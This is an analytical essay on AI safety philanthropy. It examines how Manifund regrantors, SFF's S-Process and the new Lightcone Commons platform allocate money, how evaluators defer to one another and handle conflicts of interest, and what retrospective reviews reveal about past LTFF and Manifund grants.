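The dashboard shows comments for 19 of the 25 cases in which a regrantor backed one of the eight largest projects. In the other six, regrantors gave about $65,000 in total, or 6% of the money those projects received. Three of the six were Kidd's, two were Lauren Mangla's, and one was NunoSempere's $50 for Apart Research. The largest was Mangla's $30,000 for the decision theory team.

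Manifund has said it provides more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. That is plausible for recent years, since the LTFF's last payout report explained only 6 of 141 grants. But none of these regrantors' comments is as thorough as Habryka's longest explanations from 2019.

Regrantors have a better excuse for saying little about small grants. In *Travel support for Sarah (Yuanyuan) Sun to attend ControlConf from China*, Sun asked for $1,475 to attend a conference on controlling AI systems, where she expected to be one of very few people from mainland China. Kidd gave her $502 and doesn't seem to have published an explanation. If his time is worth $100 an hour, spending half an hour on one would have cost about a tenth of the grant.

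### How much regrantors relied on each other

Five regrantors backed Forethought, which is stronger evidence that the project is good if they decided independently. If each was three times as likely to back a good project as a bad one, five independent decisions would raise the odds that the project is good from even to 243 to 1. If four of the regrantors followed the first, the odds would rise to only 3 to 1.

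The three regrantors who commented didn't cite each other. Perez wrote first and based his comment on his own use of the research. Alexandra Bates wrote last and praised Forethought's work without mentioning anyone else's opinion. Mangla and Kidd, who gave $10,000 and $5,000, left no comments, so donors can't tell whether they were following the others.

Nanda did defer, but mostly to people outside the program. He had asked Forethought to apply, yet wrote that he hadn't engaged much with its work and that he made the grant less as a personal endorsement than because it seemed obviously reasonable. He mentioned that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of it. He didn't name them, but Perez works at Anthropic, so his opinion could have influenced two of the five grants. Nanda was therefore relying largely on other people's judgment when he gave more than half of the $365,000.

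Nanda was open about this, but other donors may not see the qualification. Forethought quotes him on its website as saying that it "does great work" and notes that the quotation comes from a longer comment on Manifund. Someone who reads only the quotation could easily count him as another independent judge.

Large funders also pay attention to regrantors. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how Nanda gave $8,000 toward a review of AI safety research in 2024. Chen mentioned the review in a post, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest. If regrantors ask large funders for their views and large funders look to regrantors for promising projects, a favorable opinion can spread widely without anyone new examining the work.

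Becker relied heavily on colleagues too. In his comments on Lyptus, he credits Nate Rush in particular, and after another conversation with Rush he became less sure of his own advice that Lyptus should focus on much harder hacking tasks. This is a better use of references than a general assurance that someone is good, because Becker named his source and changed a specific opinion. But most of the $223,000 that Lyptus and Peters received depended on one team's view of them.

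Regrantors also sometimes gave more when other people showed little interest. Larsen put his last $10,000 into the decision theory project because fewer people had donated than he had expected. At about the same time, the team reported that for logistical reasons it hadn't yet used the earlier money to pay the researcher's salary. Becker gave AI Digest his remaining $31,700 in December 2025 and was disappointed that so few others shared his enthusiasm. Manifund wants regrantors to make unpopular bets like these, but such bets are also the most exposed to the winner's curse.

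### Conflicts of interest

Manifund sometimes allows regrantors to fund projects they advise, subject to a stricter check, but generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries. Regrantors often disclose lesser ties in their comments. Becker wrote that he was friends with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, two founders of the organization behind AI Digest, and didn't consider the tie serious. When Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she disclosed that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with it.

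Larsen declared no conflicts when he gave AI Digest $10,000. But AI Digest listed Daniel Kokotajlo as an adviser to the AI Village, and Kokotajlo worked with Larsen at the AI Futures Project. Many people wouldn't regard a colleague's advisory role as a conflict, and donors could see the role in the public list of advisers. Still, these disclosures depend heavily on what each regrantor counts as a conflict, whereas at the LTFF in 2019 a manager's colleagues decided what counted.

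### A regrantor's account of the work

Becker described his first budget, $50,000, in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He dates the work to the second half of 2022, but his public record shows that he received the money and made the grants in 2023. He made eight grants, ranging from $1,500 to $17,550.

He had expected his large professional network to be his advantage. Only one of the eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one, for Robert Long's research on AI consciousness, relied on private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that in-person conversations mattered more than network size, and he had spent much of 2023 alone. People also had little reason to suggest that someone start a new organization when his whole budget was $50,000.

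He was happier with his strategy of working quickly and looking for projects that were too small, obscure or politically awkward for other funders. He passed over several exciting projects because someone else could evaluate them with less effort, and grantmakers with more expertise funded all of them.

Becker doubted his judgment at first, but grew more confident when other regrantors agreed with his reasoning or deferred to it on four projects. He was also the first donor to nearly all of his grantees, most of whom later received significant money from others. This shows that his peers trusted him, but it is weaker evidence that he was right, since some of them gave partly because he had.

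Making the grants in public changed how Becker worked. He felt responsible for whether projects happened, didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers, and had to choose between projects that nobody had already approved. His earlier donations seemed careless by comparison, and he planned to stop his recurring ones and give larger sums less often. Fear of looking foolish could also push a regrantor toward grants that are easy to defend, though Becker didn't report this.

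Becker estimated that the same work would have taken about 59 hours (range 42 to 85) if he hadn't spent extra time on it for fun. That is about seven hours per grant, or one hour for every $860. The LTFF spent about one hour for every $3,300 in its busiest period, so Becker's estimate is nearly four times as much time per dollar.

In the comments on *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that his returns diminished sharply after about $10,000. The grant to Long was by far his best, and he had known from the beginning that he wanted to make it. After that, donors were relying on his taste rather than his private information. He still thought he could have spent more than $400,000 in five months on grants good enough to make.

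He was less sure that other regrantors could spend $200,000 to $500,000 a year well. More than 30% of Manifund's money at the time had gone to MATS, the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the LTFF, and he didn't think they especially needed regrantors. In the 2025 program, Forethought, Lightcone and Apart Research received 31% of the money. The regrantors Larsen and Mangla addressed this concern for Lightcone, at least, by writing that it struggled to get money from the usual funders.

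By 2025, Becker worked at METR with people who already knew Peters's research, so he had the private information he had mostly lacked in 2023. He put 64% of that year's grants into Peters and Lyptus.

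## How Lightcone Commons combines evaluators' rankings

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It asks a group of evaluators how they would spend the money, and Tallinn decides how much influence each of them gets. Like a regrantor, an evaluator can get a project funded without the others' agreement. But the evaluators in a round also discuss the applications and share the cost of projects that several of them want to fund.

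Lightcone Commons, the platform that received most of the LTFF's last money, uses a version of SFF's S-Process (short for "Simulation Process").

### How the S-Process allocates money

SFF's evaluators, called Recommenders, enter a marginal utility function for each application. This curve shows how valuable they think the next dollar would be, given how much the project already has.

Suppose a Recommender thinks the first dollar given to project Alpha is worth 10 points, and that the value of another dollar falls by one point for every $20,000 Alpha receives. For project Beta, the first dollar is worth 6 points, and the value falls at the same rate. Alpha gets the first $80,000, after which another dollar is worth 6 points at either project, so the two share the rest equally. With $140,000 to spend, the Recommender would give Alpha $110,000 and Beta $30,000.

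In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has taken part in four SFF rounds, explained how the software combines several people's curves. Each person in turn gives money to the remaining opportunity they value most. The funder enters similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one allocate another dollar. He can then simulate different choices and see which grants would result.

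The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives these totals for the three tracks in that year's round.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Planned | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
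| Synthetic Mean Recommender | Simulated | No separate figure | $3.58 million | Not applicable |

The total was $34.33 million, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of this was matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. The average Freedom Track Recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness Track Recommender. This difference probably had more to do with whom Tallinn chose to trust than with how many good projects each group found, since Recommenders often evaluated applications from outside their own track.

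The Synthetic Mean Recommender is the part of the S-Process most similar to the LTFF's average score. It combines all the Recommenders' curves, giving each person equal influence, and allocates money as if it were another Recommender. FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, probably because many people valued the organization somewhat. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, received $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

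Of the 88 recommendations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, 30 got all their money from one of the four sources in the table. The LTFF's voting rule might well have rejected some of these projects because most evaluators weren't interested in them. The S-Process instead let people who liked them decide whether to spend their share of the money on them.

### Funding orders and shared costs

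Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization Habryka runs, had already used the method for an earlier program with about five evaluators. Lightcone chose them partly for their general reasoning ability, according to its *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, and Tallinn was again the main funder. In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which would let anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year use the method.

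Each evaluator submits a funding order specifying which project should get the next dollar and up to what amount. For example, an evaluator might want to fund Alpha up to $80,000, then Alpha and Beta together, and later add Gamma. Funders can rank projects the same way, and can also put evaluators in their funding orders. A funder might let Alice direct the first $500,000 and then divide the next $500,000 between Alice and Bob.

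If several funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $10 million and wants to give a project up to $90,000, and another has $5 million and wants to give it up to $150,000.

| Part of the grant | The $10 million funder pays | The $5 million funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Next $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
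| Total | $60,000 | $90,000 |

The funder with the smaller budget pays more in total because it values the project more. If both had wanted to give $150,000, the $10 million funder would have paid $100,000.

This gives funders a reason to hide what they like. If the $10 million funder leaves the project out of its ranking, the other funder pays the full $150,000, and the $10 million funder has another $60,000 for projects that nobody else wants. Lightcone reduces the temptation by letting every funder respond when another changes its budget or ranking, and the round ends only when all of them approve the result. Mowshowitz thought people could game the system somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice, which is more plausible with eight funders who know each other than with a group of eighty strangers.

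Evaluators also share costs, so their money often funds more than they expect. If Alice directs $1 million and other evaluators pay half the cost of everything she likes, she can help fund $2 million of projects. Habryka therefore told evaluators to make their funding orders considerably longer than their expected budgets required.

#### No vetoes

On Lightcone Commons, neither funders nor evaluators can block someone else's grant. At the LTFF, one person's score of −3 could block a project that three others enthusiastically supported. On Lightcone Commons, those three could still fund it. The critic could write an objection that persuaded the supporters to rank the project lower or persuaded funders to trust the supporters less.

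As in regranting, one mistaken evaluator can therefore fund a harmful project, though the risk is smaller if evaluators read each other's objections before the money goes out. Lightcone may refuse to handle a grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

By default, the other evaluators and all the funders can see an evaluator's ranking. Evaluators can also write comments that applicants can't see. This gives funders much of the private channel that Scott Alexander asked for in 2023, with the same risk of spreading unfair comments that the applicant never gets to answer.

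#### What evaluators do and what they earn

SFF expects Recommenders to look at every application in a round. In 2026 there were more than 200, even after an initial filter, and the nominal time commitment was 30 hours. That would allow at most nine minutes per application, with no time left for discussion. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and wrote that the process was clearly breaking down.

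Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip meetings and ignore applications outside their expertise. Mowshowitz planned to leave out most projects outside his main interests. But when a project is missing from an evaluator's ranking, a funder can't tell whether the evaluator disliked it or never read it.

Lightcone's staff also give each application several ratings from one to five stars before evaluators see it. A reader of the announcement asked whether this would steer funding toward the staff's own preferences. It easily could, because an evaluator with hundreds of applications and a few dozen hours has to decide what to read first and may use the ratings to do so.

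Evaluators earn 2% of any money that funders direct through them, and the platform normally charges another 3%. If funders delegated a whole $20 million round to seven evaluators at the standard rate, each would earn about $57,000 on average. Habryka told new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work. At 50 hours each, they would spend one hour per $57,000 allocated, compared with one hour per $3,300 at the LTFF in its busiest period. Even at 300 hours each, the figure would be one hour per $9,500.

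Large grants take less work per dollar, and funders and Lightcone's staff put in time too. But the fee gives evaluators a financial reason to neglect small grants. An evaluator who recommends a $10,000 stipend earns $200, which wouldn't pay for much investigation. Recommending a $500,000 grant to an established organization earns $10,000. The fee also rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, whether or not their grants turn out well.

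Funders can also decide quickly. Habryka suggested that they spend two to three hours if they bring their own evaluator, about ten if they need to choose among evaluators they don't know, and around fifty if they want to choose projects themselves. Funders who spend ten hours reading evaluators' arguments are still choosing mostly by intuition among people who also rely on intuition.

### Paying before the round ends

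People who need money quickly can't always wait for a funding round, so SFF has speculation grantors, who can pay projects early from their own budgets. When Recommenders later decide how much a project should get in total, SFF subtracts what the project has already received.

ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after global disasters and which the LTFF rejected in 2019, got a $40,000 speculation grant in the 2025 round. Recommenders later thought it should get only $30,000. Secure AI Project received $520,000 early, but its final recommendation was $383,000.

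Organizations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's final list received about $7.67 million in speculation grants, and Recommenders later supported all but $0.59 million of it. Seven organizations on the list account for the entire $0.59 million, so the figure leaves out any project that received a speculation grant but no recommendation. The totals may therefore overstate how well speculation grantors predicted what Recommenders would want, since those projects would be the clearest wrong predictions.

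A speculation grant could also improve a project's chances, since it guaranteed the application a place in the 2025 round. Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement for a speculation grant. A reader of Habryka's announcement pointed out that SFF Recommenders could already add applications without one, and Habryka softened his description of SFF's rule.

Lightcone Commons has a similar system of direct grants, in which a funder gives a grantor a budget to spend immediately. Suppose the grantor pays a project $10,000, and the next round allocates $50,000 to the project. The project receives $40,000 more, and the remaining $10,000 refills the grantor's budget. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller.

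Grantors who can predict the evaluators' choices can therefore make more grants. For example, suppose two grantors start with $100,000 each and spend everything they have before each of four quarterly rounds. If evaluators later support 90% of the first grantor's spending and 30% of the second's, the first can give away about $344,000 over the year and the second about $142,000.

A grant to a project that evaluators would have funded anyway mostly gets money to people sooner. A grant to a good project that evaluators never come to appreciate may be the only reason the project exists, but it shrinks the grantor's budget. The system works best when an early grant gives a project time to produce something that changes the evaluators' minds.

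Habryka encouraged funders to correct for this by giving more money to grantors whose projects turned out to be highly valuable, and by partly repaying grants that narrowly missed being funded in the round. Both corrections depend on someone else recognizing that the grant was good.

A reader objected that people who didn't get a direct grant might, by the reader's calculation, wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed deadline and that later decisions should take about two months on average. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the wait to two or three weeks, which would be faster than the LTFF's median of 29 days.

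### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. In July he published a tentative list of funders.

| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| LTFF | About $2 million |
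| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These contributions add up to about $24.3 million. Moskovitz would give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

Sharing costs with much larger funders could let the LTFF's money support more projects. If only Tallinn and the LTFF wanted a $60,000 project, Tallinn would pay $50,000 and the LTFF $10,000. But Tallinn would then have $50,000 less for other projects, so the overall gain would depend on how he would otherwise have spent it. Another reason EA Funds gave for taking part was that the managers could spend the fund's remaining balance without lowering their bar much.

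The July announcement named seven evaluators for the round: Mowshowitz, Habryka, Parikh, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Lowe Lundin, head of the LTFF's successor at EA Funds, was also due to recommend how to allocate the LTFF's money.

Smaller funds could use the platform for their own purposes. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) planned to award very small grants there for research on making AI systems accept correction. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* provides a separate way to apply to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and also enters those applications in the main round.

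Applications closed on August 23. By mid-November, the funders had settled their grants and Lightcone Commons was inviting visitors to read a report on the round. The table shows the amounts planned in July, and funders could change them or withdraw until the end of the round.

The public record may also have gaps. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, each funder decides whether to publish its grants. Evaluators can publish their funding orders and show how much of each recommendation got funded, but they don't have to.

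### Whether the numbers are estimates

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has funders and Recommenders enter numbers, which it has described as estimates of each grant's marginal utility. A Recommender can draw a curve without writing down a calculation, so these estimates aren't necessarily explicit. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for a funding order and encourages them to explain it, but doesn't require them to. It gives them AI tools and a budget for running language models, and lets them decide how to use both.

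Mowshowitz found that a single marginal value had to reflect many conflicting considerations at once, and he saw no way to avoid this without complicating the process further. An evaluator may have to combine the quality of a team, the importance of its work, the chance that someone else will fund it and the risk of harm. With nine minutes per application, the evaluator has to do most of this by intuition.

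Mowshowitz also wrote that he could be useful as an evaluator because he spent most of his time trying to understand and explain the world, instead of deliberately trying to maximize the value of grants. That resembles Parikh's argument for relying on part-time grantmakers, and it suggests that Mowshowitz wouldn't want to replace his judgment with a much longer calculation.

A curve records more than a score from −5 to +5 because, like a funding order, it shows when the evaluator would prefer to spend the next dollar elsewhere. An LTFF manager who gave a project +4 didn't specify whether it should get $40,000 or $400,000. Evaluators can base part of this judgment on facts, such as an organization's budget and how much money it has already raised.

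But like the LTFF's scores, neither a curve nor a funding order reliably shows how much better one project is than another. Alpha comes before Beta whether the next dollar does thirty times as much good at Alpha or only 10% more. For one evaluator spending a fixed budget, only the order of the next dollars matters, so doubling every number on every curve would not change the allocation.

SFF averages the Recommenders' curves to make its simulated Recommender, so the size of the gaps between projects can matter. A Recommender who gives a favorite project enormous values may pull the average toward it, even though SFF weights all Recommenders equally. If those values come from intuition, the average of twelve people's curves is not a measurement of cost-effectiveness.

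Funders face the same problem when they rank evaluators. A funder could compare the results of Alice's and Bob's past grants to decide whether Alice's second $500,000 will do more good than Bob's first. The platform had no earlier rounds to draw on in its first round, so funders had to rely on evaluators' reputations, their writing and any grants they had recommended elsewhere.

### Conflicts of interest in the first round

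Habryka ran the platform, helped manage the LTFF, and evaluated applications in the round. Parikh, who was also an evaluator, led the LTFF and the ARM Fund, which were together contributing about $4 million. The fee waiver EA Funds announced covered the evaluators' 2% and the platform's 3%, so neither man would earn a fee for directing the LTFF's money. The waiver didn't address the personal ties between evaluators and applicants that had worried a reader of the closure post.

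The LTFF's participation could also help Lightcone in ways unrelated to fees. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving $10 million. Without the LTFF and the ARM Fund, the others on the July list would have given about $10.3 million, so the condition would have failed if one of the larger donors had withdrawn. A successful first round would also help Lightcone attract funders who did pay fees.

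EA Funds saw the overlap as partly an advantage. Donors had given to the LTFF because they trusted its managers, and with Habryka and Parikh taking part, those managers would still help decide where the money went. Replacing them with strangers would have reduced the conflict, but people the donors hadn't chosen would then have allocated the money.

The S-Process makes it easier for a conflicted evaluator to step aside. In SFF's 2025 round, two of the six Main Track Recommenders were Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. MIRI was recommended $1,607,000, but only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track and the rest from the Freedom Track. Whatever the reason for the difference, MIRI didn't need its own leaders' track to support it. Habryka's old worry about recusal at the LTFF matters less when several other evaluators can each fund a project.

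Stepping aside only works if evaluators recognize their conflicts and act on them. In his July announcement, Habryka asked evaluators to do basic checks for fraud but set no rule for when they should disclose a tie to a project or leave that project out of their orders. Since nobody can veto a grant, a funder who discovers a conflict can only raise it with the others or stop deferring to that evaluator.

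In November, Young suggested prediction markets on whether each Lightcone evaluator would fail to declare a conflict of interest that people later judged important. Chen had earlier proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its reasoning. Young also wanted outsiders to investigate SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving, even if the results were uncomfortable. He invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for funding, which would make them financially dependent on one of the organizations they were investigating.

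## What later results say about the grant decisions

When a reader asked in 2019 how the LTFF would follow up on its grants, Habryka replied that the managers didn't have time for solid follow-ups and he expected to look closely at results when people applied for more money. This approach misses grantees who failed and never reapplied, and those who succeeded and no longer needed the fund.

### A review of 23 early grants

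In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), an outsider, followed up on the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds two years later. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and sorted the grants into five groups.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
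| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% but didn't show how he calculated it. Of the 17 grants he could rate, six (35%) beat expectations and another five met them, which brings the share to 65%. Those eleven are 48% of all 23 grants, and the share would be 74% if the six he couldn't rate all went well. The unrated grants averaged about $48,000 each, against $30,000 for the rated ones, so the review is least informative about the larger grants. When he followed up with some of the silent grantees, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

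Sempere said he judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which is roughly what you would see if the managers' expectations had been about right. But a grant can meet expectations without anyone learning whether it was worth the money. Sempere rated a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow "as successful as expected", mostly because its organizer reported that the center had survived and become financially independent. He thought the case for its impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier.

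The table also counts every grant equally, so it would look the same if one of the 23 had produced nearly all the value. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Settling this disagreement would require an estimate of how good the best grants were, but the review has no separate category for extraordinary successes.

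Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which supports the managers' habit of relying on track records. The evidence is thin, though. People with longer records are also easier to find online, and Sempere acknowledged that knowing a project had failed may have inclined him to see its original plan as vague.

Sempere kept the grant-by-grant version private because a mistaken negative review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. The managers could have compared his ratings with their own scores from 2019. If grants with an average score of +4 had done no better than those with +3, that would have been a reason to doubt the scores, although a sample of 17 grants could only show a large difference. Nobody seems to have published such a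 comparison.

### A success and a failure

One of the two ratings Sempere published in detail was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Assuming one grant of this size a year, Sempere calculated a cost of 7 cents a view, though his figures come to about 8 cents. Miles also had other income, including about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the grant wasn't responsible for every view. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would have been cheap.

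Whether the grant was cheap depends on what the views led to. At 8 cents per view, each safety researcher who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field cost $8,000 if one view in 100,000 produced one, or $800,000 if one in 10 million did. Sempere called the step from views to researchers uncertain and difficult to measure, but still rated the grant "more successful than expected".

The managers agree with him. On the ARM Fund's website, they call their first grant to Miles one of their better ones. A commenter on a later forum post knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. That is more relevant than a view count, but it is still anecdotal.

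In the forum post *Review of past grants*, Nicolae criticized a $100,000 grant that the fund approved in July 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. The game hadn't appeared. Habryka, the primary evaluator, agreed that this made the grant bad in retrospect, though he noted that the developer might still publish something. He wrote that most early-stage projects of this kind end the same way, and that money had been very abundant at the time.

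The critic reported finding numerous other cases, many of them worse. Someone at the fund asked for the list so they could check it against the progress reports that grantees submit every six months. So the fund had records of grant results that outsiders couldn't see. The same person wrote that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results. The fund doesn't seem to have published any such evaluation before it closed.

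Grants that critics pick because they failed, or that managers pick because they succeeded, are not a representative sample. One commenter on *Review of past grants* wanted an analysis of a sample chosen to favor neither side. Another suggested spending about 2% of the grant money on an outside evaluator. Over the LTFF's lifetime, that would have been nearly $700,000, or almost $7,000 per grant for a sample of 100.

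### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it to donors. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) reports that each organization's evaluation took an average of about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can found that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. It wanted the fund to answer applicants faster and to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded for its grants. It attributed the shortcomings in both areas mainly to the rapid growth in applications.

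Giving What We Can recommended both the LTFF and a fund run by Longview, and split its own money for reducing catastrophic risks equally between them. Townsend (2023) compared the two in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview ranked its options informally, without scores and a threshold like the LTFF's. It said that it made few enough grants to keep track of how they compared, and that maintaining a metric would take time away from finding and assessing grants.

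Townsend still thought that Longview's process had less room for improvement. Longview made fewer and larger grants, spent more time on each, and sometimes recorded forecasts of what the grantee would achieve. For one older grant, he checked the forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted. His comparison suggests that a numerical score doesn't make up for too little time and written reasoning. Townsend disclosed a conflict of interest: Giving What We Can had started Longview's fund and written its public reports.

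He also warned that a better process doesn't necessarily lead to more cost-effective grants, and he couldn't say which fund made better use of an extra dollar. His team had limited expertise in the field, and experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. The 2023 recommendation is therefore based mostly on how the LTFF worked, with little evidence about what its grants achieved.

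The next evaluation will probably have the same limitation. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic-risk projects, but only one, Longview's nuclear weapons fund, was available and ready that year. Giving What We Can will evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund will be about half a year old. Sempere waited at least two years before looking for results. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* counts the LTFF's seed grant to the new fund as a positive signal, because the LTFF's managers could have granted the money themselves. That signal is another expert opinion about grantmakers, formed before the new fund had made any grants.

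### Manifund's best grants

While raising money for 2026, Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all of its regrants in hindsight. Manifund then presented Claude's first five choices and the eighth as its top hits.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 in August 2023 | Became part of Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long | $7,200 in October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
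| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000 in July 2023 | Built tools that many researchers use to study the inner workings of AI models |
| WMDP | $190,000 in January 2024 | Became the standard test of whether a model has "unlearned" hazardous knowledge |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 in 2023–24 | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in late 2023 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

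Together these grants cost about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund counts as its regranting budget to date.

Long's grant is the best example of what regranting is supposed to do. Joel Becker learned that Long, an expert on AI consciousness with good contacts at AI companies, was unsure whether to ask them for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. Long went on to found Eleos, which carried out the first welfare evaluation that an AI company had officially commissioned, on Claude Opus 4. He might have founded Eleos anyway, but the grant was only $7,200, so it needed to raise the chance only slightly to be worthwhile.

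Apollo is a weaker example, as Manifund admits, because it had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund estimates a tenfold return, based on the roughly $20 million it thinks Apollo's company raised in 2026. If that money came from investors, it partly reflects the profits they expect rather than how much safer Apollo makes AI.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was the regrantor for the WMDP grant. Richardson's earlier review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), listed three grants that weren't a good fit for the program, including $250,000 from Hendrycks to a publication run by his own organization. Richardson pointed out that a donor who admires a regrantor's own projects can give to them directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old, and that the WMDP grant would be a better example because it was similar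 and had had time to show results. The WMDP grant may well have been excellent, but if he was right about the similarity, it is little evidence of his ability to spot other people's projects.

Richardson's review is more useful than the 2026 list in one respect, because it includes grants he had doubts about. One was a $200,000 grant for a confidential Epoch AI benchmark, which he worried might speed up AI progress. But he mainly judged whether the grants suited regranting, and he said he had low confidence in his opinions.

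### The Timaeus calculation

Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, whose founding team came about half from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup:

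1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. About $143,000 came from four Manifund regrantors and $455,000 from SFF a few months later.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of 53 times.
4. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the entire regranting budget of $5.2 million.

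Manifund states that it treats all the donations in one year as a single funding round and assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the organization's "impact equity" every year. The second assumption lets it use the amount raised in place of a valuation. If donors always buy 20% of an organization, one that raises 53 times as much must be worth 53 times as much.

But when a startup sells new shares, earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it, and Manifund doesn't account for this. If donors bought a fraction *f* in each of the three following years, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million × (1 − *f*)³. The table shows how much the stake's value depends on *f* and on the share of Resolution credited to Timaeus.

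| Share credited to Timaeus | Manifund's method | If later donors bought 20% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

The claim that one grant paid for the whole program depends on the 20% share Manifund uses and the percentage later donors bought each year, neither of which anyone can observe. With the 20% share, the stake is worth less than the whole program if later donors bought more than about 12% a year. Manifund calls the 20% conservative, which is true going by the founding team alone.

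#### Funding as a measure of value

The $160 million is a cost. Coefficient Giving paid it because it expected good research, and most of that research hasn't happened yet. If Resolution achieves little, the early grant will have helped draw $160 million away from better projects, but the calculation would still show a 53-fold return.

Startup investors who overpay for shares at least lose their own money. Here the "price" is mostly one foundation's decision, made when far more money was available for AI safety than in 2023. If the typical organization's funding grew fivefold over those years (an invented figure), Timaeus would have done about eleven times as well, which is impressive but much less than 53 times.

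Manifund would like people who make great early donations to gain more influence. If those donations were identified by later funding, regrantors would do best by predicting what Coefficient Giving will like. A reader of Manifund's post proposed that a large funder that backs a project should also repay the small funder who backed it first, so that small funders wouldn't avoid projects a large one might pay for. This would help, but a regrantor who backed a valuable project that large funders never funded would get nothing back.

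Timaeus's research is better evidence than its funding of whether the grant was a good decision. Richardson reported that the team had published many papers and that its main idea, about the importance of sudden changes during training, seemed to have been confirmed, but he wrote that he wasn't well placed to judge the research agenda.

#### What would have happened without the early money

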